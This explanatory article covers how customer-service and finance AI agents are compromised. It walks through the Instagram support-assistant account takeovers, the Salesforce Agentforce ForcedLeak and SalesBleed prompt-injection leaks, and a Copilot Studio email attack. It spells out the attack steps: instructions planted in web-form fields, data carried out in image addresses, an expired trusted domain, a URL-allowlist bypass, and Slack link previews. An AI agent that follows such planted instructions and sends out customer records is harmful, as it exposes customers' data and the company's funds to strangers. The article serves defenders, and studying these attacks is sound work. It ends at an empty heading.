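# What happens when a customer-service or financial AI agent is compromised: leaked personal data, redirected payments and exposed company secrets

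## What does it mean for a business AI agent to be compromised?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to look things up or take actions, such as "find customer record" or "send payment". Companies use agents to answer customers, reset accounts, process invoices and move money, and all of these jobs require access that an outsider would want. An agent is compromised when an outsider gets it to act for them by deceiving the model, exploiting the software around it or stealing its credentials. The result may be leaked personal data (information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one), a payment to the wrong account or exposed company secrets.

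Attackers have already done this to real victims, for instance by taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. But much of what security specialists know comes from demonstrations, in which researchers carry out an attack to prove that it works, with no known victim. Demonstrations provide little evidence of how often attackers have tried the same thing.

### One support request, step by step

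*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it receives prompts, retrieves documents, reasons, generates a tool call, executes it, and feeds the result back in. An invented refund request goes through every step.

A customer tells an online kitchenware shop that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The shop, as the operator, has already instructed the AI model to be polite, check the order number against the email address, refund up to £50 without asking a person, and use the tools on a list. The software around the model places her message below these instructions and may also fetch the returns policy from the company's document store. The model then produces text, which may begin with some reasoning and ends in a tool call containing the tool's name ("find order") and the order number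 to look up.

The model only writes the request. Ordinary software then queries the database, using the shop's credentials rather than the customer's, and gets back the order record. The record holds a price, a delivery date and a delivery note that somebody typed into a web form. The software adds the record to the text so far and runs the model again. This time the model writes a call to "issue refund" for £34. The software pays the refund, adds a confirmation to the text, and runs the model once more to write the reply to the customer.

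Looking up an order is less dangerous than paying a refund. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a set of tests for banking agents, separates read tools, which return information, from write tools, which change stored data. The agent in its simulated bank has 17 tools and can use them to change contact details, reset a PIN or transfer money between accounts. The agent's basic identity check asks for two matching personal details out of four, so a thief who has bought those two details passes it.

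### Why instructions and data get mixed up

Each time the software runs the model, it sends everything as one stream of text. OpenAI (2025) shows what the stream looks like in its guide to Harmony, the format its gpt-oss models use. Each message has an opening marker, a label giving its role (system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool), the content, and a closing marker. In the guide's weather example, the stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's call to a weather tool and the temperature that came back, and the model continues writing from the end. The roles are ranked in case messages conflict, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom. The delivery note on the kettle order arrives inside a tool result, so it should have less authority than anything else in the stream.

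Training teaches a model to respect the ranking, but nothing outside the model enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older weakness in websites. Attackers used to type commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them.

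That makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material the agent reads, such as a web form, an invoice or a payment reference, and may never contact the agent. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they don't see a chatbot embarrassing its vendor as their problem.

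Role labels help, but less than one might hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used small classifiers, trained on models' internal activity, to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. In three of the models, the classifiers still rated text written in a user's style as 79% to 88% user text when it was inside a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data to an attacker, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An agent can therefore give a stranger's delivery note the authority of a customer's request if it is written the way a customer writes.

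It may be impossible to repair this completely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The result may not hold for a different architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists some possible alternatives, including blocks of text that the model can read but not obey, and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. For the products companies were buying in late 2025, OpenAI wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A given attack may still fail, but an operator cannot count on every attack failing.

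### Four routes to compromise

The simplest way to compromise an agent is to persuade it in conversation. For example, a caller who knows a stranger's name and birthday says she has lost her phone and persuades a bank's agent to send the reset code to a new number. The caller may use direct prompt injection, but a convincing story is often enough. In a demonstration, Pai and Xian put four agents through 107 scripted frauds, with another model playing the caller and fictional customers as the victims. The agents stayed secure in between 49% and 65% of the scenarios. These are poor scores for a system that can reset a PIN, but not every failure was a successful theft. An agent fails a scenario if it misses any requirement, which can include giving the correct reason when it passes the case to a human. Each agent also had only one try at each scenario.

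An attacker can also plant instructions in what the agent reads. A supplier's invoice, for example, might include a line in white type telling the accounts agent to attach the customer list to its acknowledgement. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks of this sort in real use increasingly resemble social engineering, the con artist's use of pretext and false authority. One demonstration, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, was a dull office email about a restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing. Filters that scan incoming text for malicious instructions usually miss messages like that, because detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

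Sometimes the fault lies in the surrounding software rather than the model. For example, a chat window might accept whatever customer number the browser sends, so an attacker could change one digit and be treated as somebody else. Researchers found a similar flaw in the products of ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for internal support. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reported that the security firm AppOmni had found a way to impersonate an employee using only their email address, and then to trigger agent actions under that identity, including administrators' actions. *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, dates the fix for hosted customers to October 2025. SC Media gave the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no exploitation, so this too counts as a researchers' finding.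 Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described a smaller demonstration involving the browser assistant Claude for Chrome. The assistant started certain built-in tasks on a user's click but never checked that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one.

The last route bypasses the agent's judgement altogether, so even a model that could never be deceived would not stop it. Agents reach the systems they work with through access tokens, digital keys that let one piece of software use another without a password. A thief who copied the token linking a chat agent to the customer database could download the records without sending the agent a message. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known case. Between about August 8 and August 18, 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens belonging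 to Drift, a chat application for sales teams, to enter many companies' Salesforce systems. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, the database in which a company keeps its customers, contacts and sales. The attacker exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and keys to further systems.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging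 output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it and the billing information was lost.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed that the user give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file itself. The compiler would then use the user's authority to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics.

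The kettle agent is in the compiler's position because it carries out a customer's requests with the shop's credentials. David C argues that the comparison makes the agent look better than it is, since engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". Persuasion and planted text both exploit this. In the closely related ServiceNow flaw, the platform misidentified the person giving the orders. A stolen token involves no deputy, because the thief uses the agent's authority directly.

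### The lethal trifecta, and why payments need less

Willison's quick test for whether an agent can be used to steal data is what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the data and send it to a place the attacker controls, which is called exfiltration. Even loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click can send the data out, because the address itself can contain it. Willison described ForcedLeak, a bug that researchers reported in Salesforce's agents, as a "classic" case.

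Customer-service agents usually have all three capabilities because their job is to read customer records, take messages from anyone, and reply. If an attacker sends the message, the agent can leak data directly in its reply, so the attacker needs no other channel.

Payment fraud requires less than data theft, because an agent that reads a stranger's invoice and can make payments can send money to the wrong payee without disclosing any private records. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state (which includes making payments) or communicate externally. Willison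 then objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the rule counts any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. On that reading, a payment system counts as sensitive, so the invoice agent has all three properties. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but a finance department that checks only for private data will misjudge the risk of payment fraud.

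### Compromise and plain error

Agents also do damage without any outsider's help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread requests as failures in simulated airline and retail service. Meta likewise treats agent mistakes and hallucinations (confident fabrications) as problems that its rule does not address. If the kettle agent refunds £340 instead of £34 because it misread the record, it has made an error. The payment log might look identical if a caller had talked the agent into the larger sum, but in that case an outsider would have compromised it.

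The line between an error and a compromise is less clear than this suggests. Skipping an identity check for an honest customer looks harmless, but the same error with a thief hands over the account, so a company that tolerates it remains open to attack. Not every fraud that passes through an agent is a compromise. If a con artist tricks a genuine customer into telling the agent to pay, the agent has obeyed the right person. An attempted attack is not yet a compromise either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack as separate events, because a model may read the instruction and ignore it.

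A successful attack can do only as much harm as the agent's tools allow. David C's rule of thumb is to ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

| What the agent can reach | What an attacker can have it do | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Look up and disclose names, addresses and histories | Leaked personal data, which also helps with later fraud |
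| Account controls | Change an email address, reset a PIN or password | The customer loses the account to the attacker |
| Money | Issue refunds, make transfers, pay invoices | Funds go to the wrong payee |
| Internal documents | Retrieve and reveal contracts, policies or stored passwords | Exposed company secrets, and sometimes a way into further systems |

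## How did attackers use Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts?

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to email addresses they controlled. There were thousands of possible victims. The best evidence comes from the notices that Meta, Instagram's owner, sent to US state attorneys general under breach notification laws. A company lawyer signed them, and they explain the fault in some detail. But Meta had an interest in limiting the blame, and journalists, victims and the hackers contradict the company on several points.

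### A support assistant for people who cannot log in

Before Meta introduced its support assistant, the plaintiffs in a class action over hacked accounts, *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), alleged that the company had cut its support staff so deeply that it "does nothing" for users who lose their accounts to hackers. Meta then turned to automation. It was testing the assistant on Facebook by December 2025 and rolled it out more widely, including on Instagram, on 19 March 2026, according to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The assistant could respond in under five seconds, and Meta advertised that it could reset passwords.

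Meta also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. This is much riskier than helping logged-in users, who have already given the company some proof of identity, because anyone can claim to be locked out of an account.

At the time, Meta was promoting AI as a defence against account theft. In another March post, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026), the company said its system could prevent a takeover by noticing a login from a new location followed by a password change and a profile edit.

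The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, four weeks after the rollout, and its discovery to 31 May. The abuse may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing 404 Media, says Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, though this doesn't prove that anyone had a working attack by then. Meta took at least six weeks to find the problem. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on the day Meta found it, so publicity may have exposed the thefts before Meta's own monitoring did.

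### The takeover, step by step

Pro-Iran hackers released a video of the method, and Krebs on Security described what it showed. The attacker first used a VPN to make their internet traffic appear to come from near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the support assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker typed the code into the chat and got a button for resetting the password.

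The code proved only that the person in the chat could read the new mailbox, and nothing established that the mailbox had ever belonged to the account's owner. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that its system should have rejected an email address not associated with the account, but instead sent a password reset link there. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

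The other obstacles were weak. A target's home city is often easy to look up, and Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) mentions that lists of account owners' cities circulate online. Some attackers apparently also faced an automated selfie-video check. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, reports that they passed it by using AI tools to make fake videos from pictures the victim had posted. Meta's letter to Nebraska does not mention fake selfies.

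### What the figure of 20,225 means

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users there and explained how it counted them. It included users whose password someone had reset through the recovery system, who did not have 2FA on, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had likely accessed. The company called the result an upper bound because some of the real owners may have reset their own passwords. That is plausible, since a locked-out owner and a thief who each give a new email address may look alike in the records.

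Some reporters presented Meta's maximum as a minimum. The newsletter "this week in security", in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) used both "at least" and "upper bound". SecurityWeek followed Meta's reasoning and explained that the true total could be smaller. However, the figure is a maximum only for accounts that fit Meta's definition. It excludes any accounts with 2FA that attackers got into and any they took over by another method.

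The Maine listing does not break the total down by country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the affected users, so at the same rate the whole country would have roughly 6,700. That suggests most of the victims were abroad, which would fit Meta's plan to extend help for locked-out users to more countries. The estimate is rough because attackers looking for valuable accounts do not choose their victims evenly.

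### From account control to personal data

In its letter, Meta listed the personal data that an intruder could have reached:

- email address, phone number and date of birth
- posts, photos, videos and stories
- direct messages
- account activity and interaction history
- biography and profile photo
- connected accounts and linked services

Meta wrote that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". Many thieves may have wanted only the username and never opened the messages. But direct messages also contain what other people wrote to the account's owner, and Meta's count covers only the account holders. The harm could also extend beyond Instagram to any services the owner had linked to the account.

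Once the attacker had the new password, they could see all of this data in the ordinary Instagram app, just as the owner could. The assistant did not have to reveal any of it in the chat, so a filter that checked its replies for birth dates or private messages would have found nothing to block. An agent that can change who controls an account therefore puts all the data in that account at risk, even if the agent cannot read that data.

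### Was the chatbot tricked?

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". On this account, the language model correctly interpreted a request for a reset link and passed it on, but ordinary software did not compare the email address with the one on file. If so, the same request might have succeeded through a web form without AI.

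In the published video, the attacker made a short, polite request that the system should have refused. It contained no hidden text and did not try to override Meta's instructions to the model. This supports Willison (2026), who thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Most press accounts, however, blamed the breach on what attackers said to the chatbot. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) described attackers who talked the chatbot into handing over access, and cited experts who called this class of attack prompt injection. The newsletter *this week in security* wrote that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot.

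The two explanations call for different remedies. If Meta is right, engineers can repair the check and turn the assistant back on. Schneier, a security technologist, thought Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but argued that there are many others, that they "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". By that reasoning, a chatbot could still handle recovery as long as something else decides who may have a reset.

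Meta's explanation of the immediate fault is more convincing, because the attack in the video would have failed if the software behind the model had rejected unfamiliar addresses, however easy the model was to manipulate. But "functioned as intended" understates Meta's responsibility, since the company chose to let strangers start a password reset through chat and evidently did not make sure that the check behind the chat worked.

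Schneier's objection also applies again once the check has exceptions. People who have lost access to their old email address are among those who most need account recovery, and a system that requires the old address can't help them. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to either the original address or a device the owner has already verified, which would help anyone who still has that device. If someone has lost both, Meta needs other evidence of identity, and if the model judges that evidence, an attacker has another chance to deceive it.

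In both explanations, the attacker used a power that belonged to Meta, which makes the assistant a case of the "confused deputy", a term Malwarebytes also used. Meta's version closely matches Hardy's story, in which nobody deceived the compiler either. The email address takes the place of the billing file, and the password reset takes the place of the overwriting. In the press version, the deputy is the language model, and the attacker's words confuse it.

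Human staff might not have stopped the thefts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate human support employees in the same way.

### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

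Meta's letter implies that attackers could log in only where 2FA was off. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against every account with 2FA, and they had little reason to understate what it could do. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but had not got into them.

Other reports conflict with this. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, says she lost a secondary account with a four-letter username even though 2FA was on. CPO Magazine mentions other victims who said the chatbot bypassed 2FA, and The Decoder's first article stated without qualification that the attack did.

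Part of the disagreement may come from mistaking a password reset for a takeover. With 2FA on, an attacker could still change the password but couldn't log in with it, so an owner who found the password changed could easily conclude that an intruder had got in. That would not explain Wong's secondary account if a thief really controlled it, though the thief may have used a different method. The evidence favours Meta's description of this attack, but it does not show that 2FA protected every account that thieves targeted that week.

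### Did the thefts continue after the fix?

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Next Web. Android Authority repeated, without confirmation, one channel's claim that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button, so anyone with a suitable script could still reach the assistant. Meta's letter describes a more thorough fix, in which the company disabled the assistant's recovery service, removed the faulty code and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attack. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem.

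Some accounts reported stolen after Meta's announcement may have been taken before it. Owners of little-used accounts may not have noticed for days, and Meta was sending out password reset emails of its own. Thieves could also still have been selling usernames stolen the week before. Wong's report is harder to dismiss, because Wong said that the loss of the secondary account and another unexplained password change on the main one both happened after the announcement.

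Attackers may also have moved to new methods. Malwarebytes and The Decoder each relayed a warning from The CyberSec Guru about a follow-up attack. One attack used messages with hidden characters to manipulate the assistant, and the other used Facebook's recovery process to try to get the assistant into a supposed development mode. Both would be prompt injection in the full sense. Neither article identifies a victim, so at most these count as attempts seen in use.

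### Stolen names and locked-out owners

The takeovers became news because of a few prominent accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* linked the method to the hijacking of the dormant Obama White House account and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security reported that hackers had defaced the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images and messages. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but, according to The Next Web, disputed that the hackers had used this method.

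Money was probably the more common motive. Collectors pay for short or memorable usernames from Instagram's early days, known as "OG" handles, and The Next Web found common first names and country names for sale. Malwarebytes valued a good handle at thousands of dollars. The hackers claimed that the names they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars, and The Decoder reported that two handles had a combined market value of over $1 million. These figures are sellers' and observers' estimates, not records of completed sales. Account thieves have also blackmailed businesses that depend on Instagram for marketing, according to Malwarebytes.

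Owners who wanted their accounts back often had to deal with the same automated support. Victims told 404 Media that they could not escalate the problem to a human. One person quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying and received four broken links in a row from the support AI. The CyberSec Guru estimates that Meta's manual review takes days, and a thief can resell a username sooner than that. Wong told Reuters that it took about 5 to 10 minutes to get an account back, but Wong was not a typical customer, as a former Meta employee whom reporters were calling.

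### Remedies and aftermath

Meta shut down the recovery service, required a security check on every potentially affected account and told users to choose new passwords. Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026) quotes an early email that warned of "suspicious activity" and told the recipient to reset the password. According to the Maine listing, Meta sent formal notices to users on 19 June and did not offer identity theft protection. Meta also promised to fix the email check before relaunching the service and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms.

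As of early December 2026, there is no clear public record of a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry into these takeovers, although ClassActionU, a website that looks for potential claimants, invited victims to join a possible class action. It is also unclear whether the recovery service has returned. In September 2026, a Meta product page still advertised password resets and help for logged-out users, but it listed the assistant's account actions as "coming soon to Instagram". Meta had described them similarly in March, shortly before the takeovers began.

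## How can a message from a stranger make an agent leak customer records?

A stranger can write instructions for a company's AI agent in the company's public enquiry form, then wait for an employee to ask the agent about the enquiry. The agent reads the instructions along with the rest of the record and follows them, looking up other customers' data and sending it to the attacker, sometimes inside the web address of an image. Unlike the Instagram thieves, this attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent or take over anyone's account.

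Since 2025, security firms have several times used a stranger's message to make agents built on Salesforce and Microsoft products leak customer records. Every case below is a demonstration by researchers, and nobody has publicly identified a victim. The firms sell protection for AI agents, so they have a reason to make the flaws sound alarming. But Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response to most of these reports, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

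### ForcedLeak, from web form to stolen addresses

The security firm Noma found the ForcedLeak vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. A lead is a potential customer. Web-to-Lead lets website visitors or people at a trade show fill in a form, and copies what they type straight into the CRM.

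Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes the whole attack. The researchers first looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The name, company and email fields accepted only 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000. Their instructions were only a few hundred characters long, so they would still have fit if Salesforce had cut that limit to 1,000. They submitted the form as an invented lead, and the text went into the CRM like any other enquiry.

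Nothing happened until an employee, played by the researchers, asked Agentforce to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent fetched the record, which put the planted text into the model's input. The text looked like a list of questions. Some were harmless, but one asked for the other leads' email addresses, and the last item was an instruction to end the reply with a picture whose web address contained those email addresses. The agent queried the database and wrote the reply as instructed. When the employee's screen tried to load the picture, it sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

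Agentforce was another confused deputy, because it answered a stranger's question using access meant for helping employees.

### How a picture carries data out

A web page normally contains only the addresses of its pictures, and the browser requests each picture from the server at that address. The address can end with extra text, which the server receives and can save. If an agent writes a picture address that points to an attacker's server and ends with a list of customers, the browser sends the attacker that list when it tries to load the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist. A link can send data in the same way, but only when a person or a program opens it.

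A website can protect itself by giving the browser a list of domains from which it may load pictures. Salesforce had such a list, as Willison explained. But the registration of one domain on it had expired, and Noma bought that domain for $5. The domain was still on the list, so the browser sent the data there.

The picture trick was already well known. Zenity, another security firm, traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to take data from a Bing agent. In June 2025, a month before Noma contacted Salesforce, the firm Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

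### What Noma's test proved, and how Salesforce responded

The employee's request made the attack easier because it included an explicit instruction to answer the lead's questions. Noma called it the "final optimized prompt", and a request for a one-line summary might not have worked. Noma published no success rate, so it is hard to know how often a busy sales team would set off the attack by accident. But replying to enquiries is a large part of a sales team's job, and an attacker could submit the form many times with little effort.

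In its test, Noma obtained only leads' email addresses. It said sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history were also at risk. That is plausible, because the agent could leak anything it could look up, but Noma did not demonstrate it. The security firm Varonis wrote that attackers could gain "full control of your customer records", which is a much bigger claim than the test supports.

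Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce had deployed patches by 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025). Noma published its findings on 25 September.

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs, which limits the web addresses agents can send output to. A company spokesperson quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben said the patches prevent output from going to untrusted URLs. The changes blocked that route for leaking data, but a stranger could still put instructions into the CRM, and an agent could still follow them.

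### SalesBleed: the same form, past the new control

On 24 September 2026, about a year after Noma's publication, Zenity disclosed three related weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers, like Noma's, planted instructions through Web-to-Lead. When an agent later processed the record, the instructions made it look up company names and deal sizes.

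That information was not in the table of leads. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the research, explains that the agent in Zenity's test could also read Accounts, the table of companies a business deals with. A stranger's enquiry in one table could therefore expose data about established customers in another. Zenity pointed out that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical setup also includes contacts.

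The data then had to get past Trusted URLs. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reported that this control mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters. An attacker could use these to write an address that passed the check when it should have failed. The agent put the stolen data into a picture's address, much as in ForcedLeak, and the browser leaked the data when it tried to load the picture. Poireault describes the method as "DNS-based". DNS is the system computers use to find the server behind a domain name. If the stolen text is part of the name, looking up the name can deliver the text to an attacker who runs the domain.

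Antipov also reported that Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policies had blocked the content, even though the request carrying the data had already gone out. The employee would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked.

Zenity found that customer data could also leak through Slack, a workplace messaging service that companies can connect to Agentforce. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically contacts the linked site to build a preview. If the link points to an attacker's site and has customer data in it, the preview request sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks.

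The remaining weakness was that Agentforce could reply in a Slack conversation without asking the user to confirm the message or clearly showing who had prompted it. An outsider could plant a lead that made the company's own agent post a phishing message, meant to trick employees into giving away something such as a password. Employees would have less reason to suspect this message than an email from an unknown sender.

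### What the August repair closed

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault wrote that Salesforce fully fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August and that this "remediated the issues". Antipov and 三村 both describe a longer process, in which Zenity confirmed the bypass fix on 19 August and checked on 20 August that Slack messages now identified the person behind them. By 21 September, they write, risky Slack actions required the user's approval by default, and Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain was fixed.

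The August repair therefore addressed the data theft. It should have closed both the picture route and the Slack preview route, since 三村 attributes both to the same bypass. Zenity confirmed a complete fix for the phishing problem a month later.

The repair also left planted leads in the CRM, and Antipov noted that every new request about such a lead gives its instructions another chance to work. An old planted lead could no longer be used to send data out by the known routes, but it could become dangerous again if an attacker found a new one. Noma had already advised companies in 2025 to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. 三村 observed that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and does not prevent prompt injection itself.

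Salesforce has fixed the published attack, and 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used it against a real company. The flaws have no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track known vulnerabilities, so a team that relies on CVE alerts could have missed SalesBleed.

### What "zero-click" means when an employee sets off the attack

Researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not have to open a malicious link or attachment. In SalesBleed, the employee never clicked on anything from the attacker, but Antipov makes clear that the employee first had to ask Agentforce to process the lead. Poireault's description of the attack as working "without any interaction from the victim" omits this step.

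This makes the attack less certain than "zero-click" suggests. The attacker can't choose when it happens, and it may never happen if nobody asks about the lead. However, the usual advice to avoid strange links doesn't help employees much, because they still have to ask the sales agent about enquiries and may never read the description field themselves. The delay also makes an investigation harder, because the form may have arrived weeks before the data left.

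If a company sets its agent to handle each new message automatically, an attacker no longer has to wait for an employee to ask the agent a question.

### The Copilot Studio replica

Zenity demonstrated this on a customer-service agent in 2025. Companies can use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents without writing code, and Microsoft had published a video of one that the consulting firm McKinsey built with it. The agent read incoming emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right representative.

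Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified replica of McKinsey's agent, not the agent itself. The researchers connected the replica to Salesforce because the original drew on databases of customer information. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that they used a Salesforce sandbox, a testing environment.

The researchers first emailed the agent and got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. They then asked for the full contents of one file, which the agent emailed to them. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Finally, they told the agent to use its Salesforce lookup tool and send them the results. It replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

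The attack was strictly zero-click, because no employee took part at any stage. An incoming email started the agent, which could send email itself. The agent put the records in the text of an ordinary reply, so the attacker did not need a picture, a link or an expired domain, and a control like Trusted URLs would not have helped.

Zenity told Microsoft about the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The researchers confirmed that their emails no longer worked. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter to recognise malicious prompts, and the researchers argued that attackers could get around it by changing the wording, tone or language. That is likely, because an instruction can be phrased in many ways, but Zenity did not publish a new email that got past the filter.

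The report was public by July 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance republished it under researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat's name. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called it "sobering reading", even though its writer admitted to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, many of which are overhyped.

This result calls for caution mainly because Zenity tested a replica. McKinsey's agent may have had protections that the researchers did not copy, and nobody has shown that it would have leaked anything. But Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and changed the platform, so the weakness was not simply a mistake in Zenity's copy. Zenity also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were "wide open" to similar attacks, according to CX Today. This figure is better evidence of how many agents strangers can reach than of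 how many would leak data.

Zenity criticised McKinsey for letting any email start the agent, and advised companies to list the addresses that may do so. This is sensible for an internal agent, but a customer-service agent is harder to restrict because new customers, and existing customers with new addresses, would not be on the list.

In December 2025, another security firm showed that an attacker does not always need to send an email. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test travel agent that revealed other customers' records, including credit card details, in response to a chat message. This was direct prompt injection, and the attacker could read the data in the chat.

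### ShareLeak, PipeLeak and the argument over configuration

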